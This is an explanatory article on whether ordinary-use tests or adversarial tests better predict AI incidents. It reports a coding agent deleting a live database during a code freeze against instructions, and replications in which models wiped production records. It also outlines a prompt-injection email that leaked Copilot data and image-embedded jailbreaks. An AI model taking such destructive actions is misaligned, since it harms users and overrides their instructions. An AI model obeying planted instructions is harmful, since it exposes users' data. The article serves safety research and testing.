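# Natural-condition failures and adversarial failures as predictors of AI incidents

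## Two kinds of failure and what it means to predict an incident

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can fail in use for two broad reasons: either it handles an ordinary situation badly, or somebody sets out to make it fail. Developers test for both before release. They run the system on samples of normal work and count the errors, and they attack it and count the successful attacks. People deciding whether to release, buy or insure the system can use both kinds of score, but it is still unclear what either implies about later incidents, meaning events in real use in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. One kind of test may still predict incidents better than the other, or each may predict something different.

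### Failures with and without an adversary

A natural-condition failure is a failure on an input or situation that arose in ordinary use, without anyone trying to cause the failure. For example, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, issued a recall in June after several of its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). One San Francisco passenger said his car reached roadworks on Highway 101, drove through the cones and sped up (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*). Waymo recalled its cars again in November over closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Road crews and police officers had created all these situations without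 trying to make the cars fail.

An adversarial failure is one that someone causes on purpose by choosing or altering what the system receives. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that putting a traffic cone on the hood of a driverless car froze it until someone removed the cone (KQED, *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*). *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who has stopped dozens of Waymos by setting out cones, which the cars' software treats as the edge of a no-go zone. His cones may be identical to those at a roadworks, but the failures are adversarial because he placed the cones to stop the cars.

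In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) similarly define an adversarial input as one that an adversary supplied, whether or not the input is otherwise unusual. They were responding to research that had largely narrowed to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, usually small, that an attacker computes to make a model err. For example, altering a few pixels can make an image classifier relabel a picture that looks unchanged to a person. Gilmer and colleagues argued that defences against such changes mostly addressed abstract games with no link to a specific security concern, since real attackers can often submit whatever they like. A cone on a hood, for instance, is neither small nor hidden. A good score against perturbations is therefore evidence about only a narrow part of adversarial failure.

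Misuse is separate from failure because the system does what the user asks, and the user does harm with it. *Suspected Thief Flees Scene In Waymo With Stolen Goods* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a thief rode a Waymo to a San Francisco yoga studio, left it idling outside, and rode off in it less than three minutes later with stolen activewear. Better driving would not have prevented the theft, so it makes no sense to count the theft as a failure of the car.

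The same division works for language models, the systems behind chatbots, and for agents, in which a language model decides which software tools to call and acts on the results. In July 2025, without any attack, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, although the customer had told it many times to change nothing without permission. Reports attributed the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by rebuilding the event offline. In the rebuilt version, an agent fixes a bug and then runs the project's tests, as a programmer normally would, and the tests wipe 1,206 production records. A control version differs only in that the tests write to a temporary database. Current models destroyed the records in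 about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

One adversarial failure in a language model involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read a user's mail. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything in the message. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a language model reads so that the model follows their instructions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public disclosures, lists the case as demonstrated rather than realised because nobody documented harm to a customer. It therefore counts here as a failure but not as an incident.

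One example of misuse is a fraudster asking a language model agent to write and send deceptive messages, and the agent complying. AgentHarm, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), measures whether agents refuse harmful requests like this, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it does not cover failures that arise without an adversary. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that users devise to get past a model's refusals, are hard to classify because the user intends misuse but must first defeat the system's safeguards, which is an adversarial failure.

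### Real inputs, chosen because they are hard

Some test inputs lie between the natural and the adversarial. A natural adversarial example is an unmodified real input that somebody selected because models get it wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected such photographs for a test set, ImageNet-A. For the dragonfly category, they downloaded 81,413 pictures from the nature site iNaturalist. They removed every picture that a widely used classifier, ResNet-50, recognised or gave more than a 15% chance of being a dragonfly, which left 8,925. They then thinned out repeated types of confusion, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear photographs from those by hand.

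The pictures are unaltered, and the photographers weren't trying to fool a classifier. If a deployed system misclassified one, that would be a natural-condition failure. Yet the researchers chose the pictures by following the classifier's mistakes, much as an attacker would. ResNet-50 fails on all 80 because they were selected that way, but only about one in nine dragonfly pictures passed the filter in the first place. The final set proves that the failures exist and gives a good idea of what they look like, but the filtering removes the information about how common they are. Although the pictures are natural, this is a worst-case test, which means it uses inputs chosen because the system fails on them, regardless of how often they occur in use. For prediction, how a tester chose the inputs matters at least as much as where they came from.

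### Four things a test might predict

The most demanding task is to predict the rate of incidents, such as the number per month or per million miles. This requires an accurate estimate of the absolute failure rate, which takes a great deal of testing when failures are rare. A system that fails on 2 ordinary tasks in 100,000 will complete a test of 10,000 such tasks without an error about four times in five. A system that never fails would get the same result, but this one would fail around 20 times in a million tasks.

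Ranking systems requires less information than predicting how many incidents each will have. Someone choosing between two systems needs to know only which will have more incidents. A test that overstates every system's failure rate tenfold gives the wrong rates but still ranks the systems correctly.

A developer who wants to fix something before release cares more about what kind of incident could happen than how often it will. The Copilot demonstration was useful because it exposed a mechanism, even without an estimate of how often attackers would try it. But a test can only reveal the kinds of failure its cases cover. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for prompt injection, and found that an attacker triggers every case, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database with no attacker involved, as Replit's did.

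Most current tests hardly address the severity of the worst incident. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates and that only 36 distinguish degrees of harm. Pass rates count trivial and disastrous failures alike, so they cannot show whether a system that fails rarely is less dangerous than one that fails often. A high average can also hide frequent failures on one kind of case. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) distinguishes reliability, a high proportion of correct outputs, from robustness, which requires that an output would still have been right had circumstances differed slightly. It gives the example of a disease that 2% of patients have. A model that almost never reports the disease will be right about 98% of the time but will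 miss nearly everyone who has it.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A team of testers might find the exploit that would cause the worst incident a system could have, but be very wrong about how often that incident would happen because hardly anyone tries the exploit.

### What the number of incidents depends on

The rate breaks down into a sum. Over any period:

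expected incidents = (ordinary exposures × failure rate × share uncaught) + (attack attempts × attack success rate × share uncaught)

An exposure is an occasion on which a failure could occur, such as a mile driven, a task done or an attack attempted. The share uncaught is the fraction of failures that no safeguard stops before they do harm, and it can differ between the two terms of the sum. Filters against prompt injection look for planted instructions, so, as Wang and colleagues observe, they don't help when an agent destroys data during ordinary work. Requiring the user to confirm an action can stop both kinds of failure. In the replications where Wang and colleagues required confirmation, none of the five models they tested caused harm.

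Consider a hypothetical agent, ignoring safeguards, that does one million tasks a month and fails on 2 in every 100,000, causing 20 incidents. If attackers also make 500 attempts a month and succeed 10% of the time, they add 50 incidents. Attacks then cause most of the incidents, so resistance to attack matters more for predicting the total. If the same system faces only 50 attempts a month, attacks add 5 incidents, and the failure rate on ordinary tasks matters more. The two sources are equal at 200 attempts a month, or one attack for every 5,000 tasks.

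Exposure can reverse a ranking as well. Let the agent above be system A, and let a rival, system B, fail half as often on ordinary tasks but give way to attacks twice as often:

| Invented systems, one million tasks a month | 50 attacks a month | 500 attacks a month |
|---|---|---|
| A: fails on 2 tasks in 100,000; 10% of attacks succeed | 20 + 5 = 25 incidents | 20 + 50 = 70 incidents |
| B: fails on 1 task in 100,000; 20% of attacks succeed | 10 + 10 = 20 incidents | 10 + 100 = 110 incidents |

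B is the safer choice below 100 attacks a month, and A is safer above that. Even perfectly accurate robustness tests of both systems would not settle which to buy, because they measure how often a system fails when it meets a difficult case. How often it meets one depends on the customers and the attackers.

Tests of ordinary hazards have a similar problem. In the laboratory replication of the Replit deletion, the estimated chance of harm was about one half when a shared database was present. Converting that to a failure rate per task requires the share of tasks that involve a shared database, which only records of real use could supply. If the share were 1 in 25,000, the failure rate would be 2 in 100,000, the figure in the example.

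Yu and colleagues estimated a platform's yearly copyright liability this way, using rough real-world figures. On one benchmark, OpenAI's older model GPT-4 Turbo failed in 0.6% of copyright-related cases. They assume 3.6 million queries a year, about 1% of them jailbreak attempts, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to legal action, and typical damages of $31,591. Multiplying these gives an expected liability on the order of $10,000 a year. The estimate is probably high, since the 1% includes jailbreak attempts unrelated to copyright, and Yu and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. A much larger platform or an unusually severe award would make the liability 100 to 1,000 times larger, even with the same 0.6% failure rate on the benchmark.

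Their second illustration concerns American teenagers who talk to chatbots after a suicide attempt. One OpenAI model and one Anthropic model each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues still put the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's, mainly because they estimate that 59% of the teenagers use OpenAI's platform and 3% use Anthropic's.

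### Bad luck and opponents

The number of ordinary tasks and the number of attacks also change differently over time. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes most engineers as programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by bad luck. Designers of cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that machines use to verify each other's identity, have to assume that an opponent controls the network. They are programming Satan's computer, which may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Needham had himself helped to design a protocol with a flaw that went unnoticed for seventeen years. The flaw matters only if someone sits between the two parties and relays their messages, so no amount of honest use would have revealed it.

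Anderson and Needham noted that surveys of banking systems and utility meters had found that the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. Direct attacks on the encryption were rare. A test built around ingenious attacks can therefore miss the attacks people actually make. Anderson and Needham also hoped that lessons from Satan's computer would help with Murphy's, but whether work against attackers also reduces ordinary failures in AI is an empirical question.

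Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, adds that attackers respond to incentives, whereas natural events break components at rates that nobody controls. A system attracts more attackers as more people depend on it. Devising an attack may take rare skill, but its inventor can then package it so that almost anyone can launch it. Running several copies of a service protects it against chance faults, because separate machines tend to fail independently, but an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

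This affects the worst case even when the expected number of incidents stays the same. In the earlier example of 500 monthly attempts with a 10% success rate, most months will bring between 35 and 65 incidents if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. But the attackers might instead all share one new exploit each month, with a 10% chance that it works against every copy of the system and a 90% chance that it works against none. The average is still 50 incidents a month, but on average nine months in ten would have no incidents and one would have 500.

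### What evidence would settle the question

The direct evidence would be test scores and later incident counts for the same systems. Researchers would test each system on ordinary tasks and under attack before its release, then log its incidents in use by cause and severity. They would also record the number of tasks and, as far as possible, of attempted attacks. With enough systems, they could fit forecasts on some and check which score better predicts incidents in the rest. They would have to do this separately for the rate, the ranking, the kind and the worst severity, since the better predictor might differ for each.

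People who build the tests know that this link is weak. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found a disconnect between how useful the benchmarks were meant to be and how useful they are in practice for deployed systems. The developers also lacked a clear idea of how to close this gap. Five interviews are too few to show how large it is.

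Lists of past incidents don't contain enough information to compare natural-condition and adversarial failures as predictors. Wang and colleagues found no attacker behind 62 of the 72 agent incidents with real-world harm that they studied. This describes the mix of harm so far but doesn't show which test would have predicted it. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry cannot yield failure rates because it doesn't count how much people used the systems. The missing counts matter most for attacks. Five successful attacks in a month could come from 50 attempts against a weak system or from 5,000 attempts against one that stops all but 1 in 1,000. If attackers then make 5,000 more attempts on each, the weak system will have about 500 more incidents and the strong one about 5. Incident counts can still test a predicted ranking of two systems that do the same work for the same customers and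 attract the same attackers, even if nobody knows how many attacks there were.

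## The case for testing under ordinary conditions

Some researchers think a system's error rate on inputs like those it will receive in use is the best predictor of its later incidents. They argue that much adversarial testing measures attacks that hardly anyone carries out, and that only a sample of ordinary use can show how often a system fails.

### What attackers are free to do

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences against adversarial perturbations and found that nearly all assumed the same rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, such as a photograph of a cat, and may alter it only within a fixed mathematical distance of the original. The attacker searches within that limit for the alteration that most increases the model's error. The defence's score depends on how many inputs the model still classifies correctly.

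To see whether real attackers face such limits, Gilmer and colleagues listed five levels of freedom and looked for a plausible attack at each:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a given input with changes that nobody could notice | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving perturbation: a given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past copyright software |
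| Non-suspicious input: anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor disguises his face to fool cameras while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input: anything that carries a certain payload | A spammer's email must still advertise the product |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind odd cropping, so the pirate doesn't need to hide it. Subtle changes may help some attackers go unnoticed for longer, but if an invisible change fails, they can try a visible one. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on a classifier of handwritten digits that was then the best at resisting small perturbations. When they altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also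 typically caused an error within about six attempts.

Papers on perturbations often cite the risk that someone will subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied with a photograph of a stop sign that had fallen over. Knocking down a sign requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack signs they should have, so a car has to cope with missing signs even without an attack. In this case, a test of ordinary hazards also covers the most practical attack. Gilmer and colleagues add that a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but misreads more unaltered signs "does not seem obviously desirable".

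An attacker may not need to alter an input to make a model fail. If a model gets 1% of ordinary inputs wrong, an attacker who submits them at random will find a failure after about 100 tries on average. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many of the defences they reviewed increased the error rate on unaltered inputs, which made the models more vulnerable to this attack. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in pictures, in effect carried out the attack when they got it to misclassify pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone.

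### How attackers behave

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from scenarios, while Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. A gradient describes how a model's output changes with each small change to its input, so an attacker can use it to choose which changes to make. Most research attacks use gradients, but calculating them normally requires access to the model's internals.

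Apruzzese and colleagues searched the public AI Incident Database and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites built to steal information such as passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers also analysed 100 potentially adversarial pages by hand and found old tricks, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo, but no sign that anyone had used gradients.

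The effort an attack takes may explain this. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed only 320 queries but were the last of the top four teams to finish. The third-placed team used 608 queries and finished first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time, and a criminal with little time might prefer the third-placed team's method.

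Real attackers also have to get past more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as having several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers stop most attacks, so few reach the deep learning model at the bottom. A test of that model alone would be a poor measure of how much spam gets through.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses before others do, had a similar experience with language models. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe its work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, where they adapt the earlier paper's title to say that "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". In the team's tests, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused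 typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers put the instructions on top of an image. In another product, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component rather than the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than the computed strings that have attracted so much research.

The red team also plays users with no hostile purpose, such as someone in distress who turns to a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a system to produce harmful content for such a user than for someone who worked to extract it. They complain that most AI safety research assumes adversarial intent and overlooks accidental failures.

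This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The red team's successes prove that simple attacks work, not that criminals choose them, although the forum traffic suggests they do. The phishing sample consisted of pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would have excluded any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector was confident it was genuine. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. Later papers still rely on their finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intruders on computer networks, cites it without adding new observations of attackers. It does add a practical reason to believe the finding: outsiders can't see such a system's gradients, and the system isn't designed to answer their queries.

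Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers avoid demanding methods because most models are easy to jailbreak. If so, better defences against easy attacks could make the demanding ones worthwhile.

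### Why a representative sample gives a rate

Testers can estimate a model's error rate under ordinary conditions without knowing how attackers behave. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants a model to classify MRI scans as malignant or benign. A foreign company trained the model on its own data, so the hospital needs to know how well it works on local patients and equipment. The hospital can draw a random sample of its own scans, establish the right answer for each, and divide the number of errors the model makes by the number of scans.

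This estimate is unbiased, which means that if the hospital repeated the exercise many times, the average result would equal the true error rate for the scans it sampled from. Any single estimate will differ from the true rate by chance. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true error rate and n is the number of scans. If the model errs on 2% of scans and the hospital checks 1,000, the standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 1.1% and 2.9%. Halving the uncertainty would take 4,000 scans. That could be expensive, since confirming a diagnosis may require a biopsy. Even so, Li and colleagues call testing a model without considering where it will operate "meaningless", because no learning algorithm is better than all others in every possible setting.

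A set of failures that testers searched for, like the dragonfly photographs in ImageNet-A, can't be used to estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Testers could correct for the search only if they knew how likely they had been to pick each case. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) points out that tests designed to find failures aren't representative, but that representative tests of an accurate model reveal few failures to learn from.

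The size of the smallest successful perturbation does not necessarily indicate how easily a model will fail by chance, as Scher and Trügler (2022) explain in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*. Suppose random measurement noise affects two inputs. A tiny change to the first would alter the model's prediction, but only in one of a few directions, while the second needs a larger change that could go in many directions. Noise might be equally likely to alter either prediction, although an attacker would find the first much easier to change.

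Scher and Trügler then ranked predictions from two small standard datasets in two ways: by the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and by the chance that random noise would change the prediction. The two rankings partly differed. The experiment compared individual predictions within each model, so it doesn't show that perturbation tests would rank two competing models wrongly. They also invented the noise, and on one dataset, assuming a different pattern of noise changed the estimates. The random-noise method therefore also depends on knowing what conditions the model will meet.

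The argument also has a philosophical version, based on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For an algorithm, this means usually being right where people use it. Vandenburgh points out that opponents can fool people too. Someone could disguise a mule as a zebra, but zoo visitors can still know a zebra when they see one if such tricks are unlikely at that zoo. By the same reasoning, a model's weakness to an attack matters only if the attack is likely enough where the model operates, and the model's owner may be able to prevent the attack by controlling who has access.

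Vandenburgh only partly supports the case for ordinary testing, because he argues that reliability alone is not enough for trust. He also accepts that a model may need to withstand attack in settings such as social media bot detection, where nobody can secure the inputs and bot makers have good reason to develop sophisticated attacks.

### When the sample misleads

A random sample is unbiased only for the conditions the testers sampled. Vandenburgh describes a model that detects Covid but mistakes SARS for it. The model would score well at a hospital with hardly any SARS patients and badly at one with many. People may also change their behaviour once they learn how an algorithm makes decisions. Guerriero and colleagues warn that a model's real accuracy may be much lower than the estimate if use drifts from the sampled conditions. Deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations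 with a new model, can keep the sample recent, but future use may still differ from it.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, dissented from part of their paper on similar grounds. He argued that the test sets in most academic benchmarks don't necessarily reflect the conditions a model will face, including the presence of an attacker. For security, it also matters whether an error is easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat it, and whether other models share it. An attacker can exploit one predictable error repeatedly, even if it almost never occurs by chance.

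Goodfellow proposed choosing between models according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. He cited a comparison of an undefended image classifier with two that were trained to resist perturbations. One of the defended models was a better choice than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and the other was never the best choice. Developers can therefore choose by ordinary accuracy if they expect attackers less often than that, and by the score under attack if they expect them more often, assuming that attackers use the method in the test.

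A low error rate on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee safety from attackers. Gilmer and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on an artificial dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million. Someone submitting ordinary inputs at random, as in the test set attack, would need more than 100 million tries on average to find one. The test set attack therefore shows only that a high error rate makes a model easy to attack. A random sample can also miss rare failures, even severe ones.

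The evidence about real attackers counts against only one kind of adversarial test. Gilmer and colleagues still wanted researchers to run adversarial tests on defences, but with more realistic attacks, including visible changes that preserve an image's content. Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend adversarial testing, using simple attacks on whole systems.

For some systems, attacks are part of ordinary use. A random sample of a week's email includes spam written to get past the filter, so it measures both how well the filter resists current attacks and how often it blocks genuine mail. When attacks are rare, a random sample can contain far too few to measure how often they succeed. In the earlier example, attacks on an agent caused half the incidents when there was one attack for every 5,000 tasks, but a random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain only about two attacks.

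## The case for testing against attacks and worst cases

A random sample of ordinary use contains few attacks and few rare failures. Some researchers therefore want testers to search for inputs that break a system, including inputs that nobody has sent it yet. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons: some systems have real adversaries, a search can find failures too rare to turn up by chance, and attacks reveal differences between machines and people that ordinary test scores don't show.

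People will attack a spam filter, a malware detector or an ad blocker for as long as they profit from its mistakes. Carlini and colleagues are less sure that people will attack self-driving cars, since there may be little financial reason to do so. But people also attack for reasons other than money, as when activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars with cones in protest.

Machines roughly match human accuracy on many ordinary image tasks, but under attack their accuracy can drop to the level of random guessing, far below that of even the least informed person. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that machines make decisions in a fundamentally different way. If so, machines may also fail on ordinary inputs that no person would find hard, and developers who rely on their own sense of difficulty won't think to test those inputs. Attacks would then be a useful guide to the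 kinds of incident to expect, though only evidence from ordinary use could confirm this. People who see a picture only briefly also fall for some adversarial examples, so the difference between people and machines isn't absolute.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in a random sample is

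1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the failure rate and n is the number of conversations. For a sample of 1 million conversations, the chance is about 10%, so nine samples in ten would contain no dangerous answers at all. Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a system fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would then have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing that it ever fails.

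A sample without dangerous answers sets only a loose limit on how often they occur. Testers who see none in 1 million conversations can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 per million, because a sample that size would still contain none about 5% of the time if the rate were 3 per million. At that rate, a service that handles 1 billion conversations would give 3,000 dangerous answers. At a rate of one in 10 million, it would give 100, and testers would have needed a sample of about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

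Developers with access to real conversations face the same limit. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would reach about 0.003% of traffic, the threshold they had set for detection. A misbehaviour just below that threshold could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses. Williams and colleagues argue for sampling ordinary use, but they call traditional evaluations "crucial for stress-testing and capturing tail risks".

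At a rate of 100 in a billion conversations, rude replies are a problem a company can apologise for, but working instructions for a weapon could do more harm than all the system's common errors together.

A complete search would avoid the sampling problem. Suppose testers could check a car's vision system on 1,000 road scenes under every possible lighting condition, and it misread 30 of the scenes in at least one condition. Random changes in lighting could then cause errors on at most 3% of those scenes, because

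share of scenes misread in random lighting ≤ share misread in the worst lighting

This holds in any climate, so the testers don't need to know how often each kind of lighting occurs. If the search found no errors, lighting would never cause one on those scenes. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that if a powerful adversary fails to break a system, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't break it either.

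Sampling can also help forecast failures too rare to show up in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a particular harmful response. A query with a 1-in-10,000 chance will almost always look safe if testers try it once, but it could do harm in a service that receives many like it. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, so they could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. For ordinary use, this weakens the rare-failure argument. But the forecasts work only if later queries resemble the tested ones, and attackers may deliberately send something different.

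### Attackers who choose and learn

If attackers make 500 attempts a month on an agent for a year and all 6,000 fail, then by the same arithmetic as before, the success rate is probably below 1 in 2,000, or one successful attack every four months. That estimate holds for next year only if next year's attempts are like this year's. But once an attacker finds a method that works, all 500 attempts in the following month might succeed.

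Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security came to rely on probabilistic risk assessment, a method with origins in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. Its analysts used the formula

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences

The attack term in the earlier sum for expected incidents similarly multiplies the number of attempts by their success rate. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. He also argued that analysts should model how intelligent opponents adapt, because assigning probabilities directly to their actions can produce mistaken estimates.

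Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrated the problem with an invented record of past attacks:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed nearly twice as often with B as with A. A's overall success rate is about four times B's only because elite attackers mostly chose A. A defender who knows only the totals will think A is more effective. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group will succeed more often. A developer could make the same mistake with logs of attacks on an AI system if skilled attackers had so far concentrated on one method.

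Attackers can also do research before they act. In another example from Brown and Cox, attackers must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for either. If the attackers know only these odds, they should choose B, so defending only against B seems best. If they can find out in advance whether B will work, defending against both plans is better. There is a 40% chance that they learn B won't work and try A instead, so defending against both saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B.

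The simple forecast is sometimes right. If research could change the odds only slightly, the attackers would choose B whatever they learned, and Brown and Cox agree that the defender should then protect only against B. But people who attack a public chatbot are often closer to the well-informed attackers, because they can test a method on their own account before using it to do harm.

Ezell, one of the analysts Brown and Cox had criticised, and a colleague, Collins, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They also quoted an evaluation of a US defence project to forecast political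 crises. Naive models, based on recent events and a few facts such as population size, came close to the project's target of 80% accuracy. But a model that only projects recent events forward will miss every new outbreak of conflict.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that breaking risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequences was suitable in principle. But it also cited Cox's warning about pitfalls in such tools, and said these were sometimes minor but at other times might invalidate the results.

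Brown and Cox's examples prove that past frequencies can mislead a defender, but the examples use invented numbers, so they can't show how often this happens. Their argument also counts against using adversarial tests to forecast a rate. If attackers change their methods, a 10% success rate in a test may predict next year's rate no better than a 10% success rate in last year's logs. Brown and Cox recommend hedging against several possible attacks and building systems that can withstand disruption or recover quickly. Adversarial tests can help with both by showing which attacks are possible and how much harm they could do, even if nobody knows how often they will happen.

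### What a pass or a failure implies

A pass is reassuring only about the changes the testers searched, and they can rarely search every allowed change. Carlini and colleagues explain that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate average performance. Finding the exact worst case requires finding the most damaging allowed change to every input, which is usually too hard to compute. Testers instead run an attack and use the worst result it finds as an approximation. In the road-scene example, an incomplete search that found failures in 3% of scenes would show that at least 3% were vulnerable, but the guarantee about random lighting requires knowing that at most 3% are.

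Weak searches for damaging inputs have misled many researchers. Carlini and colleagues report that most papers proposing defences against adversarial examples soon turned out to be wrong. Some defences manipulate the gradients that an attack follows, so the attack fails even though the damaging inputs still exist and an attacker who knows about the defence can find them another way. Carlini and colleagues therefore want testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to design new attacks against it. They think tests that only reuse existing attacks have very limited value.

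Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that can't resist small perturbations will almost certainly be weak against more realistic attacks too. They accept that a model that does resist them may still fail against the attacks it meets in practice. They don't claim that a model weak against small perturbations will fail more often when nobody attacks it.

A worst-case failure can reveal almost nothing about the ordinary failure rate. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, review evidence that for virtually any image a neural network classifies correctly, some tiny change will alter the answer. Random noise usually has to be very strong to have the same effect. A test with weak random noise would therefore miss the vulnerability, while an adversarial test would give the same network a failure rate near 100%. The worst-case rate is still an upper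 limit on the ordinary rate, but a limit near 100% is useless as a forecast.

Language models present a similar problem. OpenAI keeps sets of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that previously led its models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used them to predict whether different kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common after a new model's release. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these predictions got the direction right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Predictions from deployment simulation, which used a random sample of past conversations, were right 92% of the time. The comparison concerns misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic as a whole, so it doesn't show that the challenging prompts would be equally poor at predicting which model would better resist a new attack.

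### Current models against determined testers

The British government's AI Security Institute employs experts to try to break AI safeguards. By December 2025 it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A test that only checks whether a determined expert can break a system therefore can't rank these systems, because they all get the same result.

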